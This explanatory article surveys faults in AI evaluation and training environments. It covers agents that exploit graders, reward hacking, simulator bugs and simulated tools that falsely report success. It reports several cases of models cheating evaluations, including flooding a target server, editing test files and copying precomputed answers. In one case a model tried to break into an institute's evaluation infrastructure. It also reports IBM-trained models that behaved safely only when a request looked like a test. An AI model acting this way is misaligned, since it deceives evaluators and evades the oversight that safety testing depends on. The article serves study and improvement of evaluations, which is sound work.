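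By far the highest figure, 4.8%, came from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a particular known vulnerability. Some tasks counted as solved when the target server stopped responding, and several models overwhelmed the server with data instead of exploiting the vulnerability. The grader worked as coded, so this was a specification error. A reader would have concluded that the models could turn a published vulnerability into a working attack. If a model passed 20% of its runs and 4.8 points of that came from the shortcut, about a quarter of its apparent successes would be false. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this kind of error makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and the score does not measure the model's willingness to take the shortcut.

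Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because it puts models that stick to the intended task at a disadvantage, as NIST's *Background* points out. *Background* also cites a larger effect than CAISI's own. When the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the measured performance of models with search tools fell by about 15%.

Agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag-guessing on Cybench tried it at least once, and none guessed correctly. Five models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the harness restores those files before grading. A well-built harness can therefore keep the rate of successful cheating low even when agents try to cheat.

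### What an exploit proves

A single successful exploit proves that an environment has a flaw, but it proves much less about the agent. Sims's creatures didn't know there was a rule about energy, so calling them cheats would be silly. Whether an agent cheated is a more serious question for language models, since they can read instructions, but CAISI deliberately defines cheating by the evaluator's intent and doesn't try to judge what the model understood. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that some of its prompts lacked the relevant rules. The Cybench prompts did not forbid looking up solutions, and the CVE-Bench prompts did not require models to use the specified vulnerability.

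The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a narrower definition that is more informative about the agent. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly against the rules. Every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs of AISI's cyber evaluations. More capable models did not consistently try more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. When asked afterwards, models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time.

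One of AISI's cases involved both a faulty environment and worrying behavior by the agent. A misconfiguration had made the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The task score alone would have shown only a failure, which a reader would have attributed to lack of skill.

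An agent's exploit rate is d × u, where d is the probability that it finds a given bug and u is the probability that it exploits a bug it has found. An agent that finds 10% of bugs and exploits 90% of those has a rate of 9%, and so does an agent that finds 90% and exploits 10% of those. The first agent's rate will rise sharply if it gets better at finding bugs. Ordinary evaluation logs rarely separate d from u, partly because nobody knows how many bugs there were to find.

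### Loopholes planted on purpose

Researchers can plant vulnerabilities in a test environment themselves and check whether agents exploit them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 text games, in a benchmark called Hack-Verifiable TextArena. In each game, the agent also gets a simulated file system with a few basic commands. In single-player games, the researchers hide a file with the solution, plant a bug in the game's code, or both. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Code records each exploit automatically, so no person or model has to judge the run. Developers can also use a program to search for unknown vulnerabilities before a test is used.

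Each of 12 models played five series of three games in every environment. A series counted as hacked if the agent used a planted hole at least once. On average, models hacked 17.2% of series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Among the types of hole, bugs had the highest rate, at 34.8%, compared with 17.5% for reading the opponent's instructions, 12.7% for hidden solutions and 3.8% for changing what the opponent sees. Only five environments had planted bugs, so each model played just 25 series with them, and rates of 28% and 40% differ by three series.

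The planted bugs are more informative about agents than the hidden files are. The prompts didn't forbid looking around the file system, and an agent might open a hidden file out of curiosity. The planted bug in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, lets the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. But a weak player can also make that move by mistake. Counting how often the same models attempt it in a correct version of the game would show how much of the 34.8% comes from such mistakes.

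Roth and colleagues argue that most of the hacking is deliberate, because models discuss it in their reasoning and almost always repeat it once it has worked. The reasoning is decent evidence, but the repetition is weaker evidence because the ant in the maze also repeated its exploit. They also found that hack rates mostly rose as the games got harder, and that forbidding hacks outright reduced the rates, but not to zero.

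*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer office-like work, such as cleaning data and searching logs. The environment has weaknesses that are common in practice, such as a grading script or a file of precomputed answers in a folder that the agent can read. Thaman didn't add any special ones, which often makes the benchmark a better guide to real evaluations. The code separately checks whether the result is correct and whether the agent exploited anything.

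Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest success rate (87.9%) and the second-highest exploit rate (11.8%). In one run it copied the precomputed answers instead of analysing the log, and the grader marked the result correct. Human reviewers checked 50 of the flagged runs and disagreed with the flag in three, where the agent had listed the contents of a folder but not used them.

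Thaman then varied task difficulty and the environment separately. Harder versions of the tasks kept the same loopholes but roughly doubled the median number of tool calls an honest solution needed, from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be individually reliable. Restricting file access and tightening the checks cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The models were the same throughout, so an exploit rate describes an agent in a particular environment and can't be assumed to hold in another.

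In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), agents had to build models that predict numbers or labels, and the data contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but did not help on a hidden one. Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score illegitimately. Telling agents not to use such shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop. The 60.2% is debatable because in one task the shortcut was to look up earlier results for the same user or device, which is good practice if the same users will appear again. The 54.0% is better evidence because those agents had been told not to use such shortcuts.

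Four models took part in both this benchmark and Hack-Verifiable TextArena:

| Model | BaitBench, all runs | TextArena, average | TextArena, planted bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 69.4% | 9.5% | 36% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.2% | 20.2% | 8% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 50.0% | 8.5% | 28% |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 20.8% | 19.0% | 40% |

Kimi K2.5 looks the most honest in BaitBench and the least honest with planted bugs, partly because 99 of its 178 BaitBench runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, its rate was 46.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest rate on planted bugs, but its TextArena average is the highest because it often read or altered its opponent's instructions. None of these columns should be treated as a general measure of honesty.

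### Faulty training environments

A fault in a training environment can also change how an agent behaves after training. Thaman's results hint at this. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, and its exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

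IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a more direct test from 2026. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen built four training environments with deliberate loopholes, which they call vulnerability games, and used reinforcement learning to train several language models in them without instructing the models to cheat. In one, models graded their own answers and were rarely audited, and they learned to say they were right whether or not they were. Another rewarded summaries for sharing words with a reference text, and the models wrote summaries that scored well but were less useful. In a third, the model could alter the field that held its score, and did so instead of solving the task.

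According to IBM Research, models that had learned one exploit were generally better at finding or using others, and a "student" model trained on the output of a cheating "teacher" also cheated more. IBM doesn't report rates, so the size of these effects is unclear. IBM also describes the problem as arising even when the reward is correct, but in the summary game the reward was a poor measure of quality.

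In the remaining game, which is the most troubling for safety evaluation, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and the models learned to behave safely when a request was written like a test and unsafely otherwise. An auditor who writes formal prompts could then get a perfect safety score from a bug-free evaluation environment, because the fault was in the training environment. Rewriting the same requests the way ordinary users type, with slang and spelling mistakes, would show whether the model still behaves safely.

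## Simulator and interface bugs that changed results unnoticed

When an agent exploits a bug, the result is often visibly odd, such as a simulated ant inside a wall or a score forty times the old record. Many simulator bugs instead give every agent slightly wrong numbers, but the agents still learn and the results look normal.

### Contact forces that were always zero

The ant from the maze also appears in a simpler task, called Ant, in which it only has to run forward. Ant is one of a set of robot tasks built on the MuJoCo physics engine. The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, estimates that hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers have used the set.

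In versions 2 and 3 of the task, each observation had 111 numbers. The first 27 gave the positions and speeds of the robot's parts. The other 84 were contact forces, six for each of 14 bodies in the simulation, and they were the agent's sense of touch. The same forces entered the reward. Farama Foundation's *Ant*, the task's documentation, gives the formula:

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

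The healthy reward is 1 for each step that the ant's torso stays within a set height range. The contact cost is 0.0005 times the sum of the squared contact forces, after each force is clipped to between −1 and 1.

Older releases of MuJoCo computed contact forces at every step. MuJoCo 2.0 stopped doing so by default, and the Ant code didn't call the routine that computes them. All 84 force values and the contact cost therefore stayed at zero. The simulation didn't crash, because zero is a valid value for a force.

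The Gym user pratikac (2019) pointed out in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the simulated ant's contact forces should not be zero when it is standing on the ground. Others in the thread found the same zeros in Humanoid, a two-legged robot, and noticed that both robots' rewards differed from those under older MuJoCo versions. The maintainers advised staying on the old release.

That did not resolve the issue. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran ten million random steps, and all 84 contact-force values were zero throughout. By then the installation instructions specified MuJoCo 2.1.0, so anyone who followed them got the bug. The same test program produced many non-zero forces on MuJoCo 1.5.

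The missing penalty was small for Ant. One of the 14 bodies is the fixed background, which never registers a force, so at most 78 values can be nonzero. The penalty therefore can't exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step, or 39 points in a 1,000-step episode, compared with the 1,000 points the agent earns just for staying upright. The effect of losing the observations is harder to estimate, because the agent had less information but also fewer inputs to process.

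This kind of bug could distort a safety evaluation much more. Contact force is an obvious measure of how hard a robot hits things, and a researcher who used it as a cost would have recorded zero for every agent, however violently it crashed. The value of s in the formula for the reported unsafe rate would then be 0.

### One name, several tasks

Version 4 addressed the bug by leaving contact forces out by default and disclosing the omission. Version 5 restored them without the six useless values for the background.

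| Version of Ant | Values observed by default | Contact forces | Contact cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v2 and v3, MuJoCo before 2.0** | 111 | 84, working | yes |
| **v2 and v3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later** | 111 | 84, all zero | always zero |
| **v4** | 27 | none | no |
| **v5** | 105 | 78, working | yes |

Scores on different rows aren't comparable, because the agents saw different things and earned points under different rules. Version 5 also fixed the healthy reward, which earlier versions had given on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. By default the episode ends as soon as the ant is unhealthy, so this added only about one point. But if a researcher switched that ending off, a fallen ant would have earned 1 point per step. Version 5 also corrected a log entry for the control cost that sometimes contained the contact cost instead.

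The first two rows have the same name but describe different tasks. Gym's developers had promised a new version number for any change to an environment, but only the underlying engine, MuJoCo, had changed. A paper that reports results on "Ant-v2" without giving the MuJoCo release doesn't identify which task it used.

Users in pratikac's thread disagreed about how much this damaged published work. One argued that comparisons across MuJoCo releases were pointless, but that comparisons of methods on the same release were still valid. Another worried that several papers might find method X worse than method Y under MuJoCo 2.0 when X would still win under 1.5. Both can be right, because a fair comparison on the faulty task shows which method is better on that task, while readers usually want to know which is better on the task described in the documentation. Nobody in the thread gave an example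 where the ranking changed between releases.

### Lost collisions and lost rewards

The same thing happened with Pusher, in which a robot arm must push a small cylinder to a target. In Gymnasium issue 950, *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, the user HernandezEduin replayed a trained agent under several releases of MuJoCo. Collisions stopped working in 3.0.0, and the arm passed through the cylinder. An April 2024 entry on OpenAI's *Issues* page for the original Gym appears to report the same problem.

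MuJoCo's developers attributed this to the environment's model of the arm and the cylinder, not to a bug in the engine. The model made the cylinder almost weightless, which older releases of MuJoCo tolerated. With one revised model, the arm still occasionally went through the cylinder, and with another, the cylinder moved far too slowly. The maintainers agreed that Pusher-v4 should not run with MuJoCo 3.0 or later.

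A missed collision in Pusher is fairly easy to notice because the cylinder doesn't move and the agent fails. If the cylinder had been something to avoid, such as a person's hand, the arm would have passed through it without penalty and finished its task early, so the bug would have looked like skill.

In AntMaze's continuing mode, the episode goes on after the ant reaches the goal, and the goal moves somewhere else. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2023), the code moved the goal before calculating the reward. It therefore measured the ant's distance to the new goal, and the reward was zero in every step of every episode, whether or not the ant had succeeded. The September 2023 release swapped the two operations. Farama had first released its version of AntMaze that January, so the bug may have been there for eight months.

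The same release also fixed a distance check that was supposed to keep the ant's starting position away from the goal but left out the maze's scaling factor. Because of this bug, the ant could start in a state that already ended the episode. A safety test would count such a run as a success with no collisions, even though the ant did not have to navigate the maze.

Even a bug that directly affects only the reward can lower the recorded cost, because an agent that never receives a reward has no reason to move and rarely hits anything if it stays still. Researchers would probably notice the missing reward, but they might blame the learning algorithm.

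### Falls and time limits

Mistakes at the end of an episode are subtler. Many algorithms learn by setting a target for the value of each state:

y = r + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. When an episode terminates, the target is y = r. In Ant, a fall terminates the episode, while reaching the 1,000-step limit only truncates it.

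For an ant that earns 1 point per step, with γ = 0.99, future reward is worth about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so the target at the time limit should be about 100. If the interface reports the time limit as a true ending, the target is 1, and the algorithm learns that running steadily at step 1,000 is about as bad as falling over. If the interface instead reports a fall as a time limit, the algorithm adds an estimate of future reward that the fallen ant will never earn.

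In safe reinforcement learning, mistaking a time limit for a true ending can distort estimates of future cost as well as future reward, because the algorithms usually estimate both. Ji and colleagues discount future cost with γ = 0.99. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 25 per 1,000 steps, which is exactly their limit if an episode lasts that long. Its cost is 0.025 per step, and its discounted future cost is about 2.5. If the code treats the time limit as a true ending, the target for the last step falls to 0.025, a hundredth of the correct value. The recorded total for the episode remains correct, so the mistake would not show up in the log. The error shrinks for earlier steps, but 100 steps before the end it can still be more than a third of its full size.

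*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) recommends letting the agent see how much time is left if the task has a real deadline, and having the algorithm treat the limit as a truncation if it is only there to keep training runs short. Gymnasium's two flags make the second approach possible, but only if all the software between the environment and the algorithm passes them on correctly.

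### Safety Gym

Safety-Gymnasium is a successor to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite for measuring whether agents respect safety constraints while they learn. Ji and colleagues write in their project's description that they fixed several bugs in Safety Gym, and link to a separate bug report. An appendix to their paper describes some of the problems, which affect different parts of the environment and are not all bugs.

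The clearest bug was in Safety Gym. Its agents, like those in its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, perceive the direction and distance of nearby objects through lidar. One of Safety Gym's types of lidar, called natural lidar, could not detect objects low on the ground, so a robot that relied on it might hit them repeatedly. The recorded cost would be accurate, but a reader would blame the learning algorithm for collisions that the robot could not foresee. Experiments that used another type of lidar would be unaffected.

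Safety Gym also declared every observation to have a range from minus infinity to plus infinity. Ji and colleagues note that this caused confusion but no wrong behaviour. But it made range checks useless, since any number passes. Safety-Gymnasium still declares infinite limits for the Point robot's motion sensors.

Their complaint about cost concerns a design choice. By default, Safety Gym reduced the cost of each step to 0 or 1. Nudging a vase and smashing into it both cost 1, and so did touching a vase while standing in a hazard. This was intentional, since the code has a switch for it and a comment explaining it, but it can still affect whether a robot is judged safe. A robot that spends 20 steps breaking two rules at once has a cost of 20, which is under the usual limit of 25. If each violation counted separately, its cost would be 40.

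Ji and colleagues also adjusted the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to reduce their excessive oscillation. A steadier robot is easier to steer around a hazard, so costs measured in the two suites may differ even on tasks with the same name.

It is unknown how much any of this changed published comparisons. Ji and colleagues compare their implementations of several algorithms with older ones, but they don't run the same algorithms in both the old and the repaired environment. It is unclear whether anyone else has. Without that comparison, old Safety Gym results are best read as applying only to Safety Gym, with its particular lidar, cost rule and wobble.

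The successor, Safety-Gymnasium, has also had problems. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/safety-gymnasium issues and pull requests* lists a report by the user ameesh-shah that a setting for random layouts kept the layout the same regardless of the random seed. If the report is correct, an evaluation with ten seeds would have tested the agent on the same layout ten times, making the results look much more consistent than they should.

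### Faults between the environment and the algorithm

An environment can also work correctly while the software around it corrupts the data passing in or out. Gou and Lu (2026) collected examples from widely used software, including some they found themselves, in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*. RLlib, Tianshou and CleanRL are used to train agents. PettingZoo is an interface for environments with several agents, and SuperSuit converts such environments for use with other software. SMACv2 is a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft.

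| Software | What was wrong | Part affected |
|---|---|---|
| **RLlib** | An agent with no previous observation received a reward of 0 instead of its real reward | reward |
| **Tianshou 0.4.2** | Rewards earned during the opponent's move disappeared | reward |
| **PettingZoo 1.22** | Continuous actions with one dimension became whole numbers | action |
| **SuperSuit** | Information from the reset overwrote the last observation of an episode | final observation |
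| **A wrapper for SMACv2** | The algorithm trained on filler steps of dead agents as if they were real | episode end |
| **Gymnasium 1.3** | In one reset mode, the log dropped the first reward and one step of most episodes | log |
| **CleanRL with Gymnasium 1.3** | The log recorded no episodes | log |
| **RLlib 2.53** | Where agents shared a module, the log gave one agent's return instead of the sum | log |

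None of these faults raised an error, but some could easily matter for safety. If PettingZoo truncated a braking command of 0.7 to 0, the vehicle would not brake. In many board games a player loses on the opponent's move, so an agent trained with the faulty Tianshou could miss the penalty it most needed to learn from. SuperSuit's fault would corrupt the estimate V(s′) at a time limit, which depends on the last observation.

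Gou and Lu exposed the Gymnasium fault with a simple environment. The reward is 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, and so on up to 5, when the episode ends, so every episode should have a return of 15 and a length of 5. They ran three episodes in each of two copies. The log was right for the first episode in each copy, but gave a return of 14 and a length of 4 for the other four episodes. Losing one step matters in an episode this short, though it would hardly matter in an episode of a thousand steps. Gymnasium 1.4 fixed the fault.

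The fault in CleanRL is more excusable, because CleanRL specifies Gymnasium 0.29 and the log was empty only with the newer release. An empty log is also much easier to notice than a return of 14.

The list shows that such faults occur, but not how often. Gou and Lu gathered it from their own work and public bug reports, and it doesn't measure the effect of these faults on any published result.

### Why successful training proves little

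An agent's ability to learn is weak evidence that its environment works correctly, because learning algorithms adapt to whatever they are given. Researchers often take it as a good sign, and Gou and Lu admit that it had been their evidence that their software worked with environments on another machine. Before version 5, one of the walking robots in the MuJoCo set had a friction of 1.9 on its left foot and 0.9 on its right. A policy can adapt to this difference by learning an uneven gait, and researchers routinely used the task despite the bug.

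Some invented numbers show how little such a success is worth. Suppose 30% of new environments have a serious fault, and training succeeds in 95% of the correct environments and 80% of the faulty ones. After a successful training run, the chance of a fault is still

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 27%

The exact height of the learning curve isn't much help in detecting bugs either, because it varies a lot between random seeds. When Gou and Lu injected faults, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten unless every value was wrong.

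Faults in the cost are even worse, because they can make training go better. On the first level of the Goal task with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues report a reward of 26.32 for the algorithm that ignores cost, compared with 20.52 for CPO and 13.90 for RCPO, which both try to limit it. If a bug set every cost to zero, CPO and RCPO would have nothing to limit, and their rewards would probably rise towards 26. The researchers would then report high rewards and no safety violations, as they had hoped to.

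Looking at the raw numbers is a better check, and it can take very little work. JamesKCS recorded the smallest and largest value of each observation over many random steps and immediately saw that 84 observations were zero throughout. The method raises some false alarms, because the six values for the background are always zero even when everything works. It would also have missed the uneven feet, because their sensors returned plausible, varying numbers throughout.

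## Simulated tools that do not do what they tell the agent

The dead contact sensors in Ant showed up as soon as somebody looked at the raw numbers. A language-model agent gets text instead of numbers. If it calls a simulated tool to cancel a booking, for example, it receives the same confirmation whether or not the code behind the tool changed anything. Many graders assume that the tool worked.

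Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked 34 simulated tools in four benchmarks against the tools' descriptions. All 34 are supposed to change something, such as a bank payment or a medical record. For most of the tools, they turned the description into a contract, called the tool, and compared the environment's state before and after. They confirmed seven faults in tools and one in a grader. Their checker misses many faults, so a tool that passed may still be broken.

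They included two of the benchmarks because they already knew of faults there, so the results can't show how common such faults are in general. Few people had looked for these faults, however. Three earlier auditing projects had published 27 categories of benchmark fault, and none covers a tool that reports success without having done anything. Reviews often concentrate on the tasks. *SABER* (2025), for example, reports correcting contradictory booking policies and ambiguous instructions in the customer service benchmark τ-bench, but such corrections don't fix a tool that falsely reports success.

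### Medical orders that nobody recorded

MedAgentBench consists of 300 physician-written tasks that an agent carries out in a simulated patient record system. The agent sends GET requests to read records and POST requests to create new ones, such as prescriptions or referrals. Half of the tasks only involve retrieving information, and the other half can involve creating a record.

When the agent sends a POST request, the benchmark's code checks only that the request is in a readable data format. It then returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" but never creates the record. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 50 of the tasks, for a total of 1,000 runs. The agents sent 189 orders for services such as tests and referrals, and afterwards the record server contained none of them.

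The benchmark's paper documents this design. The record server takes about 90 seconds to start, so the developers chose to forward only requests that read data, and nothing gets written. The agent doesn't know this, because its instructions cover only how to format a request.

The grader searches the transcript for POST requests that are followed by the success message and compares their content with the expected order. It never checks that the new record exists. In 60 of the 150 action tasks, it uses only the transcript. In the other 90, it also reads the record server, but only to determine the expected order, which can depend on a lab value.

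The benchmark's action success rate therefore measures how often the agent sent the right request, or correctly sent none. It ranged from 0% to 71.33% for the 12 models in the original paper, and no patient's record changed in any of those runs. The headline figure of 69.67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 combines this rate with the success rate on information tasks. Readers may well take such figures as a guide to real use. Black, one of the developers, argues in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* that people need to know how often such agents make errors, and what type, before using them.

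The missing record probably matters little for comparing how well models write orders. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) deleted the order from each of 60 correct runs but kept the agent's final answer, which said the order had been placed. The grader rejected all 60, so it does not accept the agent's claim as evidence of an order, though it does accept the tool's message.

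The false message could still hide a real error. *Same Patient, Different Order* reports a test that sent the same order to two addresses on the actual record server, which created the order at one address and refused it at the other. The benchmark reports success for both, and the agents in the paper sometimes used the wrong one. None of the 251 passing runs did, so the message never turned a misdirected order into a pass. It may have lowered some scores, because an agent that received the server's error could have corrected the address.

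The grader's bigger weakness is that it ignores how the agent arrived at the order. Ghafouri removed a required lab check from 38 correct runs, and the grader accepted all 38. On a real ward, ordering potassium without checking the patient's level could be dangerous. This is a specification error if anyone reads the score as a measure of safe practice. The problem seems to be rare in ordinary runs, though. A stricter checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 runs that the grader accepted. In those nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had not looked up the lab result that justified this.

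Any effect on safety scores is an inference, because MedAgentBench doesn't report one. Suppose a researcher reused it to look for dangerous prescriptions and inspected the records after each run, as OpenAgentSafety's scripts inspect the final state. If an agent prescribed ten times the correct dose, the order would not appear in the records, so every agent would look safe and s would be 0 in the formula for the reported unsafe rate. In a test of honesty, an agent that repeated the tool's message that an order had been placed would appear to be lying, because the records would contain no order. Ghafouri avoids both errors by having judges assess the requests themselves, and describes these as proposed orders, not completed ones.

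### Phone lines, payments and calendars

The benchmark tau2-bench tests customer service agents for an airline, a shop and a phone company. One of its tools adds mobile data to a phone line. According to the tool's description, the line must be active, but the code that enforces this is commented out, so it never runs. When the auditors tried the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 GB, billed the customer $80 and reported success.

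Another tau2-bench tool cancels flight reservations without making the seats available again. A log message in the code reads "Seats release not implemented!!!", but agents never see it. This finding is weaker because the evidence that the tool should release seats also comes from the developers' notes, not from anything the agent reads, so the researchers report it separately from their headline results.

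AgentDojo, with its planted instructions, is more directly about safety. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the US AI Safety Institute extended it for a joint exercise with its UK counterpart. It is also the only benchmark for which the audit gives a meaningful rate, because the researchers eventually covered all 25 of its state-changing tools. At least five don't match their descriptions:

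| Tool's purpose | According to the description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| **Change a scheduled payment** | The agent can set whether the payment recurs | Can turn recurrence on but not off, and reports success either way |
| **Update a user's details** | New values replace the old ones | Skips a new value if it is empty |
| **Reserve a rental car** | The booking has an end time | Leaves the end time out of the booking but repeats it in the reply |
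| **Invite someone to Slack** | The invitation goes to an email address | Never uses the address |
| **Cancel a calendar event** | The event disappears from the calendar | Marks it as cancelled but still lists it |

The first two faults have the same cause. The code uses one test to check both whether the agent supplied a value and whether that value is "true", so when the agent sets recurrence to "false", the code leaves the setting unchanged. If an agent tries to stop a monthly payment this way, the tool returns a success message but the payment continues.

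A sixth tool adds people to a calendar event and is supposed to email them, but has no access to a mailbox. The researchers confirmed this by reading the code, but did not count the tool among the five because their checker crashed on it.

Such faults could affect a security score, but this too is inference. If a planted instruction made an agent invite an outsider to Slack, a grader that searched outgoing mail for leaks would find nothing. An agent that checked its work might see a cancelled event still in the calendar and delete something else to get rid of it, which would look reckless.

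The fourth benchmark, MM-ToolSandbox, tests agents that use images as well as text. It has one confirmed fault, a minor one in which a payment app tool accepts an option for sorting results but never passes it on. The researchers could not trace the consequences because the grading code is in a package they could not obtain.

### From a faulty tool to a changed verdict

A fault in a tool may not affect any score. Bellibatlu and colleagues distinguish three levels of consequence. A task is *exposed* if its grader reads a field that the fault can make wrong. A run *reaches* the fault if it calls the tool in circumstances where the fault matters, such as adding data to a suspended line. A *verdict change* occurs if the grader's result would have been different with a correct tool.

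| Faulty tool | Exposed tasks | Reference solutions that reach the fault | Verdicts changed in runs built to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add mobile data (tau2-bench)** | 1,135 of 2,285 | none | 1,120 of 1,120 |
| **Cancel a flight (tau2-bench)** | 50 of 50 | none | 0 of 6 |
| **Change a payment (AgentDojo)** | 3 of 16 | none apparent | not tested |
| **Reserve a car (AgentDojo)** | 19 of 20 | none | not tested |

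Exposure alone can be very misleading. All 50 airline tasks are exposed because the grader reads every field when it compares the whole database with the one that the reference solution produces. This comparison is also poor at revealing the fault, because the reference solution runs through the same faulty tool. If both runs cancel the same flight, both databases contain the same error and still match. In AgentDojo, 18 of the 19 exposed travel tasks count as exposed only because the researchers' program could not determine what the grader reads, and none of the benchmark's travel tasks calls the car rental tool.

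The figure for mobile data needs similar care, because the 2,285 tasks are everything in the benchmark's generated file, whereas the tau2-bench paper evaluates a subset of roughly 114. To test whether the fault could change a verdict, the researchers altered the 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool so that the agent suspends the line, adds the data and then reactivates the line. The grader passed all 1,120 runs with the faulty tool and failed all of them with the repaired tool, which blocked the agent from adding the data.

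The failures are arguably correct, since the customer never received the data. The problem is the passes, in which the agent broke a documented rule and got full marks. But the researchers designed these runs to break the rule, and nobody knows how often a real agent would do so. If a safety test used the tool's refusals to count broken rules, this fault would produce false-safe errors. That is again an inference, because tau2-bench reports task success.

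The number of exposed tasks is undefined for MedAgentBench because its grader takes the order from the transcript and never reads the record that the tool should have created. Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim an effect on any specific published number for any of the four benchmarks.

### Tool faults that did affect a safety measurement

Other researchers have documented such an effect in their own work. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) concerns whether business agents stay within the scope of their instructions, and reports four silent faults that its authors found in their simulated tools during pilot runs:

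- A search with unfamiliar syntax returned no results instead of an error, so the agent concluded that nobody matched.
- The tools ignored misspelled field names, so a search that should have filtered the database returned all of it.
- Every request for a portfolio returned the same plausible figures.
- Records stayed in the order in which the researchers had generated them, so even a very broad search returned only the fifty most compliant.

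The last fault made it impossible to measure whether agents' actions overstepped their instructions. An agent could try to reach records outside its scope, but the tool never returned any, so the agent looked obedient whatever it intended. No test failed, and the researchers found the fault by looking for ways their tools might be protecting the agent. They invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45, so the false result didn't reach their published findings.

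A flaw in how an environment provides tools can also make agents look much less safe. Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Indirect Prompt Injections* that the benchmark gave the agent these tools even when it had not selected them. When they let GPT-4o choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The lower figure may understate the risk, because an agent that had not selected the attacker's tool at the start may have been unable to follow the planted instruction later.

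The same benchmark's tools return fixed replies, whatever the agent asks for. The benchmark's measure of usefulness checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, so a model that called every tool at every step got a perfect score.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also repaired AgentDojo, where they found different faults from those in the audit. Some planted instructions overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, which made the task impossible. Some graders also rejected correct work if the agent sent an extra message. After both problems were fixed, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Before the repair, a reader could have blamed the attacks for failures that the environment caused.

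### When a simplification is harmless

Bellibatlu and colleagues judge all their cases by one principle, that a simplification is benign "exactly when it is advertised", meaning that the agent can read about it. A developer's good intentions or a comment in the code don't make it benign. Developers can fix a mismatch by changing either the tool's behavior or what it tells the agent, so they could repair the Slack tool equally well by sending the email or by removing it from the description. By this principle, MedAgentBench's missing write is acceptable, but the message that the write has happened is a defect.

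Every simulation has to leave something out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) points out that a typical agent's run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on outside systems, and that recreating the exact state of those systems can be infeasible. Using the live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. An incomplete simulation is compatible with the principle, which requires only that the description be accurate.

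A more serious problem is that disclosure can spoil a safety test. If agents knew that MedAgentBench never records their orders, they would also know that no patient could be harmed. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, like those IBM Research trained, might then behave better than it would in a hospital. Researchers who simulate deployment try to keep models from recognising the simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes checks on how easily a model can tell simulated runs from real ones.

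Simulated tools can often avoid misleading the agent without revealing the test. MedAgentBench could reply that it has received the request, which would be true and wouldn't give the test away. It could also return the record server's real error when an order is invalid, as *Same Patient, Different Order* recommends. This wouldn't require restarting the server, because a refused order changes nothing.

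Developers can also build simulated tools that work faithfully, though it takes effort. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, each task has its own record server, to which agents can send real orders. *ClawsBench* (2026) imitates Gmail, Slack and three other office services. Its developers compared the imitations with replies from real accounts, and report that they fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services as a result.

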